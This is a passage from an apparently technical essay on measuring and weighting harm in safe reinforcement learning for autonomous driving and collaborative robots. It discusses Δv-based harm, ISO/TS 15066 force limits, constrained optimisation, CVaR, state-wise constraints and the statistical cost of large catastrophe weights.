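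Harm functions can go wrong when they measure harm to the wrong party. *BAP-SRL* (2026), which trains a car to cross intersections, defines potential harm as the change in velocity (Δv) of the agent's own car. A 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2.4 km/h, so by this measure the collision is a tenth as harmful as hitting a stationary car of equal mass. The pedestrian's speed changes by almost 48 km/h. *BAP-SRL* also uses Δv only to grade the danger before a collision, and the cost of the impact is still binary.

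Most harm functions also have a maximum value. A probability of death, for example, cannot exceed 1, so a crash that kills one occupant can have the same cost as one that kills a bus full of people, unless the designer adds up the risks to everyone involved.

### Driving agents that train on expected harm

Li and Okhrin (2025) built a cost from collision probability and harm, and trained agents in MetaDrive on 1,300 traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, in *Learning to Drive Ethically*.

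1. The agent proposes a short path for the car.
2. The program predicts where other road users will be, with a margin of uncertainty, and computes the probability of a collision at each moment along the path.
3. It multiplies that probability by the harm the collision would do, where harm rises with Δv along an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.
4. For each road user, it keeps the highest product along the path. This is the road user's risk.
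5. The cost is a weighted sum of three terms: the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users, and the worst potential harm regardless of how likely it is.

Step 4 prevents a long stretch of mild risk along one path from outweighing a brief moment of high risk. The table gives the average risk to other road users in 75 scenes that Li and Okhrin held back for testing.

| Training | Risk to others |
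| --- | --- |
| No harm cost | 0.398 |
| Harm cost as a fixed penalty in the reward | 0.158 |
| Full method, cost limit of 1.0 | 0.099 |
| Full method, cost limit of 0.75 | 0.088 |
| Full method, cost limit of 0.6 | 0.071 |

Risk to the agent's own car also fell, from 0.082 without the harm cost to 0.029 with the tightest limit. These improvements are large, but Li and Okhrin used the same risk estimate for training and testing, so the results would not reveal errors in it. They also did not train an agent on a binary collision cost, so some of the improvement may come from the cost responding before a collision, which a cost based on a safety margin would also do.

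The inequality term can make the cost fall when one person's risk rises and nobody's falls. Suppose two road users have risks of 0.2 and 0, and the first two terms, the average risk and the difference between the risks, have equal weights. The average is 0.1 and the difference is 0.2, so the two terms add up to 0.3. If the car raises the second person's risk to 0.1 and leaves the first person's unchanged, the average rises to 0.15 but the difference falls to 0.1, so the total drops to 0.25.

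A clearer case for measuring harm comes from Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025), in *How to Brake?*. Three vehicles drive in a line, 5 to 10 metres apart, at about 70 km/h. The first brakes as hard as it can, and the agent controls the second, which has to avoid both the vehicle in front and the one behind. For two vehicles that collide at a relative speed ṽ, the harm to the first is

$$H_1 = \frac{m_2}{m_1 + m_2}\,\tilde{v}^2$$

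and the harm to the second is the same with the masses swapped. They tested four strategies in 10,000 random scenarios. The two learned strategies fall back on a calculated constant deceleration whenever it would do less harm.

| Strategy of the middle vehicle | Scenarios with a collision | Average harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brake as hard as possible | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| Best constant deceleration | 85.2% | 9.9 |
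| Learned with SAC, with fallback | 59.0% | 5.7 |
| Learned with PPO, with fallback | 59.7% | 5.6 |

Replacing full braking with the best constant deceleration reduced collisions by 9% but harm by 71%, so a benchmark that counted only collisions would not have reflected most of the reduction in harm.

Ranking policies by collision count can favor the more harmful one. In a separate test of 5,000 episodes, Wang and colleagues used a PPO policy from before training had converged, without the fallback. It collided in 74.7% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for constant deceleration, but its average harm was higher, at 12.2 against 9.9. The ranking reversal in the earlier example of policies A and B therefore also occurs in simulated driving.

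### Contact-force limits for robots

ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), lists limits on contact force for robots that work beside people. *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), lists the same values.

| Part of the body | Limit for sustained contact | Limit for a brief impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
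| Face | 65 N | No higher limit |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

A benchmark could turn these limits into a graded cost:

$$c_t = \max\left(0,\; \frac{F_t}{F_{\max}} - 1\right)$$

where F_t is the contact force at step t and F_max is the limit for that part of the body. A sustained force of 130 N would cost 1 on the face and nothing on the chest. The simulator would need reliable contact forces and a model of the human body detailed enough to tell which part the robot touched. It would also need the contact area, because the specification has separate limits on pressure, and a sharp tool can exceed those at a low force.

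The main weakness is that these limits only mark where harm begins. According to DGUV, the pressure limits come from an experiment in which 100 people reported when pressure started to hurt, and the force limits correspond to injuries below the lowest level of a standard medical scale. If F_max is the sustained limit, the formula above would assign a cost of 3 to a force of 560 N on the chest and a cost of 1 to 280 N, but neither source gives a reason to think the larger force does three times as much harm. Harm probably rises much faster once bones start to break. The values could also change. ISO carried them over unchanged into its main standard for industrial robot systems in 2025, but according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, work on a successor to the specification began that June.

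Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's palm, a task in which the robot has to touch the hand. Their reward for contact is

$$r = 500 + w\,(50 - F)$$

where F is the force in newtons, 50 N is their safety limit and w is the weight on safety. Without the force term, 52% of test runs exceeded 50 N. With w = 1, the share fell to 13%. The final design had w = 2 and two further terms to smooth the motion and adjust step size near the hand, and only 0.2% of its runs exceeded the limit. When they raised w to 2 without the other terms, the robot became overly cautious.

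The formula also shows why grading a reward does not make it strict. With w = 2, a contact of 250 N, five times the limit, still earns 500 − 400 = 100. The net reward for contact becomes negative only above 300 N. The agent learned to make gentle contact because it earned more, but the reward does not prohibit hard contact.

### A separate limit for each class of harm

Instead of adding all harms together, a designer can sort them into classes and limit each one. Ray and colleagues give this as the general form of a constrained problem:

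$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, k$$

J_r is the expected reward, and J_{c_i} is the expected cost from class i. A benchmark might allow an average of 25 minor unsafe steps per episode, 0.01 collisions that would injure someone and 0.0001 that would kill someone. Policy B from the earlier example would then fail even if it had only one severe step per 100 episodes and no minor ones.

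The simulator has to assign each event to a class, for example by applying thresholds to Δv or contact force. Events just below a threshold then count much less than events just above it, and all events within a class count the same. A designer should also make the classes cumulative, like Waymo's crash categories.

Setting a separate limit for each class of event avoids the need to agree on relative weights in advance, but training still produces them. A Lagrangian method gives each class its own multiplier λ_i and maximises the reward minus the sum of λ_i × J_{c_i}. The ratio of two multipliers is the number of events of one class that the agent will accept in place of one event of the other. Training adjusts this ratio until the policy meets both limits, whereas fixed weights stay the same even if the policy exceeds a limit.

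A near-zero limit makes this adjustment erratic, just as rare, large costs do. With the limit of 0.0001 above, a policy that caused a fatal collision in 1 of every 100 episodes would be 100 times over the limit, yet 74% of batches of 30 episodes would contain no fatal collision. The multiplier would still rise over many batches, but the agent would cause many fatal collisions in the meantime. This only wastes time in a simulator, but on a real road it would defeat the purpose of the limit.

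### Chance constraints and conditional value at risk

Two alternatives to a limit on the average, both of which Ray and colleagues mention, look at the distribution of episode costs. A chance constraint limits the probability of a high total:

$$\Pr(C \ge C_0) \le \delta$$

C is the episode cost, C_0 is a threshold and δ is the largest acceptable probability of reaching it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share of outcomes. For a share α, Eckel and colleagues define it as

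$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,C \mid C \ge F^{-1}(1-\alpha)\,\right]$$

where F⁻¹(1 − α) is the cost that only a share α of episodes exceed. With α = 0.1, CVaR is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

WCSAC, one of the algorithms in the EMCC comparison, puts CVaR in the constraint. It works like SAC-Lagrangian, except that its multiplier depends on the CVaR of the cost instead of the expected cost. Eckel and colleagues ran it with α = 0.5, the level that worked best in the original WCSAC experiments.

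Both methods work with what the simulator already provides, but neither can recover severity from an indicator cost. For example, two policies might each spend 10 unsafe steps per episode in hazard zones. In one episode out of ten, the first also leans on a wall for 90 steps, while the second also hits a person at full speed in a contact lasting one step.

| Measure | Leans on a wall | Hits a person |
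| --- | --- | --- |
| Average episode cost | 19 | 10.1 |
| CVaR of the worst 10% | 100 | 11 |
| Probability of a cost of 50 or more | 10% | 0% |
| CVaR of the worst 10%, if hitting a person costs 1,000 | 100 | 1,010 |

With indicator costs, both measures rank the policy that leans on a wall as the worst, because they detect episodes with many unsafe steps rather than one very severe step. The ranking changes only in the last row, where the cost itself includes severity.

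CVaR, the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, gives limited protection against rare events. Since costs are never negative, CVaR cannot exceed the overall average divided by α, so WCSAC with α = 0.5 can be at most twice as strict as a limit on the average. Suppose one episode in 10,000 contains a catastrophe with a cost of 1,000 and nothing else adds cost. The average is then 0.1, and CVaR is 0.2 for the worst half of episodes and 10 for the worst 1%. CVaR reaches 1,000 only when α is 0.0001 or less, and estimating it at that level takes far more than 10,000 episodes.

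A chance constraint ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold. With C_0 = 50, episode costs of 50 and 5,000 count the same. The constraint works better when the designer defines the event directly, as in "a fatal collision in at most one episode in 10,000". It then amounts to a separate limit for the worst class and poses the same difficulty in training.

### Constraints that hold at every state

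All the constraints so far let safe moments offset unsafe ones. A state-wise constraint applies to each situation separately. In the version that Ray and colleagues cite, the expected cost of the agent's next action must be at most d in every state s:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[c(s,a)\right] \le d \quad \text{for all } s$$

If c is an indicator and d is 0.01, this constraint still allows a 1% chance of a violation at every step. Over 1,000 independent steps, an agent at that limit would almost certainly have at least one violation.

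*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two methods that work state by state. Feasible Actor Critic replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a function λ(s), usually a neural network, so that the pressure to reduce cost can be high in one situation and low in another. It still relies on an estimate of expected future cost, so a rare catastrophe can remain invisible to it. The other method, a safety layer, checks each action before the agent carries it out and finds the nearest acceptable one:

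$$a_t^* = \arg\min_a \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu(s_t)\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(s_t)^\top a + c_{t-1} \le d$$

μ(s_t) is the action that the policy proposes, c_{t−1} is the cost at the previous step, and g(s_t) is a learned estimate of how much each part of the action changes the cost. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 2, with g = 0.3, a previous cost of 0.1 and a limit of 0.4, the predicted cost is 0.7. The layer reduces the acceleration to 1, which brings the predicted cost down to exactly 0.4.

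A safety layer needs a cost that changes smoothly with the action. With an indicator cost, the estimate g is close to zero outside a hazard zone, so the layer lets every action through until the robot is about to cross the boundary. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using predicted future cost. Its method corrects any action whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, but starts from an approximately safe action because an action far from the safe range might need hundreds of corrections.

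State-wise constraints also fail when no safe action exists. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), the ideal multiplier is zero in safe states, finite on the boundary and infinite where the agent cannot meet the constraint. An infinite multiplier does not show which of two unavoidable collisions is milder. This matters in the three-vehicle experiment, where even the best strategies collided in about 59% of scenarios. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) raises a similar case, in which a person suddenly runs into a stationary robot.

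### Limiting the energy of every impact

The state-wise approach seems most useful when the constraint limits how hard the robot could hit something, because a robot can always slow down. Zanella and colleagues show how ISO's force limits lead to a speed limit. They model the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent soft tissue. The force is highest when the spring is most compressed, at which point both masses move at the same speed. The kinetic energy lost by then must not exceed the energy the spring can store at the force limit:

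$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}\,v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}}$$

For a brief impact on the forearm, F_max is 320 N. With a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, an effective arm mass m_H of 2 kg and an effective robot mass of 5 kg, the highest safe speed is about 1.3 m/s. If the arm is trapped against a table and cannot recoil, m_H is effectively infinite and the highest safe speed falls to about 0.7 m/s. A robot that stays below the relevant speed whenever a person might be within reach can still touch the person, but the force will not exceed F_max.

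This design needs good estimates of all four quantities. ISO approximates the robot's effective mass as its load plus half of its moving mass, but Zanella and colleagues point out that the true value depends on the robot's posture and the direction of impact. An overestimate makes the robot move more slowly than necessary, and an underestimate may let it move too fast to be safe.

Mulkana and colleagues used a simpler version on their real robot arm. A filter scaled down any motion with a kinetic energy above 0.30 joules, which is a speed of about 0.8 m/s for a mass of 0.93 kg. In 360 trials with 12 people, contact forces stayed below 10 N. Their claim that the filter guarantees forces below 50 N seems too strong. With DGUV's stiffness for a hand (75,000 N/m) and the hand mass of 0.5 kg from their simulation, the formula above gives a peak of about 125 N at 0.8 m/s. That is below ISO's limit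 for a brief impact on the hand but above their own limit of 50 N. The measured forces were probably so low because the policy had already learned to slow down before contact.

### The price of large weights

Returning to weighted costs, suppose that a catastrophe happens in one episode out of 10,000 and has a weight of 1,000. With W for the weight and p for the probability, the mean and standard deviation of its cost per episode are

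$$\mu = Wp = 0.1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma = W\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 10$$

The standard error of an average over n episodes is σ/√n. To estimate the mean of 0.1 to within a standard error of 0.01, a researcher needs

$$n = \left(\frac{10}{0.01}\right)^2 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ episodes}$$

A million episodes of 1,000 steps each is a billion steps, or 100 times the length of a training run for the Point robot in Safety Gym.

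The relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(np) for any weight W, because the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to W. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 observed catastrophes. A larger weight does make each catastrophe disturb the rest of training more. In a batch of 30 episodes, a single catastrophe adds 33 to the average cost if the weight is 1,000. If the weight is 100,000, it adds 3,333, and that one episode dominates the next update.

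Li and Okhrin ran into a mild form of this problem. Their costs were close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes, and the agent learned little from them under ordinary sampling. They therefore more often replayed the experiences with the largest prediction errors. At the tightest cost limit, the risk to others was 0.071 with this change and 0.165 without it.

Predicting harm can also reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate the mean cost. Suppose one episode in 100 contains a dangerous moment, and each such moment has a 1% chance of ending in a catastrophe. If the cost is assigned only when a catastrophe happens, it has the standard deviation of 10 calculated above. If the expected harm, 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, is assigned at each dangerous moment instead, the mean is still 0.1 but the standard deviation is only about 1. The same accuracy then takes about 10,000 episodes instead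 of a million.

The saving depends on an accurate prediction model. If the true chance is 1% but the model predicts 0.1%, the estimated cost will be ten times too low, and running more episodes won't reveal the error. Researchers could check the model against accident data or targeted tests of dangerous moments, such as Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes.

Early warnings may also matter more for learning than the size of the final penalty. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a driving agent gets one large fixed penalty for hitting a vehicle, a pedestrian or an obstacle, plus a continuous reward for avoiding risk. The agent learned to drive safely even when the researchers set the penalty to zero, as long as it earned no reward after a collision. This suggests a benchmark might not need huge weights in training, but it would still need to measure severity in testing.

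### Who chooses the weights?

An obvious objection to severity weights is that people don't agree on them. For example, *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) combines three indicators of danger near a robot arm. Distance and speed each have a weight of 1, and the direction the person is facing has a weight of 2. Direction has the larger weight because it is the only indicator that describes the person, a reason unrelated to how often people get hurt. A critic could fairly say that such weights give a false impression of precision.

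Leaving the weights out is still a choice of weights, however, because it makes them all equal. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) uses a crash cost of 1 for a collision with either a vehicle or a pedestrian, and few people would defend treating the two as equally bad. Any weight above 1 for pedestrians would probably be closer to what most people believe, even if they disagreed about whether it should be 5 or 500.

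Disagreement also matters less than it seems, because many comparisons come out the same under any reasonable weights. Let N_j be the number of events at severity level j or above, and let w_j be the weight of level j, with w_0 = 0. Total harm is then

$$H = \sum_j (w_j - w_{j-1})\, N_j$$

If worse events have higher weights, every difference w_j − w_{j−1} is positive, so a policy with fewer events at or above every severity level does less harm, whatever the exact weights. For example, Waymo's cars had lower rates than human drivers both for crashes with any injury and for crashes with a serious injury or death, so comparing them on those two levels doesn't require agreed weights. The ranking depends on the weights only when one policy has fewer events overall and another has fewer severe ones. A paper can then report the weight at which the ranking changes.

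### Can a finite weight represent a catastrophe?

A catastrophe, as defined here, is an event so harmful that avoiding any number of minor events would not make up for it. A finite weight seems to contradict this definition, because if a catastrophe has a weight of 1,000 and a minor unsafe step has a weight of 1, then 1,001 minor unsafe steps count as worse than the catastrophe.

A high enough weight on catastrophes makes one catastrophe outweigh all the minor violations possible in an episode, but it doesn't prevent trades between episodes, because the constraint applies to the average cost over many episodes. In Safety Gym, an episode has at most 1,000 steps, so with a weight of 1,001 no episode of minor violations can reach the cost of one catastrophe. But a policy that avoids one minor unsafe step in every episode can have a catastrophe in one episode out of 1,001 and end up with the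 same average cost. Raising the weight to a million reduces this to one catastrophe per million episodes.

An infinite weight on catastrophes prevents any benefit from offsetting one, but it also makes policies that risk catastrophe impossible to compare by expected cost. The expected cost is infinite whether a policy causes a catastrophe in one episode out of a billion or in every episode. Policies in training act partly at random, so hardly any would have exactly zero probability of catastrophe.

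Another possibility is to rank policies by their probability of catastrophe and compare minor events only to break ties. This fits the definition exactly, but any number of broken bones would be acceptable in exchange for lowering the probability of catastrophe from one in a billion to slightly less. No realistic test can measure such small differences, so in practice random variation would decide most of these comparisons.

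A separate limit on the probability of catastrophe comes closest to what the definition requires. No reduction in minor events can compensate for exceeding the limit, and policies that stay below it can still be compared with each other. The limit permits some catastrophes, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. That decision is no easier than choosing a weight, but it is easier to check because people can compare a probability per episode or per mile with the risks they already accept.

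During training, a Lagrangian method turns this limit back into a finite weight, the multiplier. A finite weight can therefore produce an acceptable policy in a particular task, although Ramirez and colleagues' cosine example shows that a suitable weight does not always exist. When one does, it depends on how much reward the agent can gain by taking risks. If the designer doubles the reward for reaching a goal and leaves the weight unchanged, the agent may accept more catastrophes, whereas the limit on their probability stays the same.
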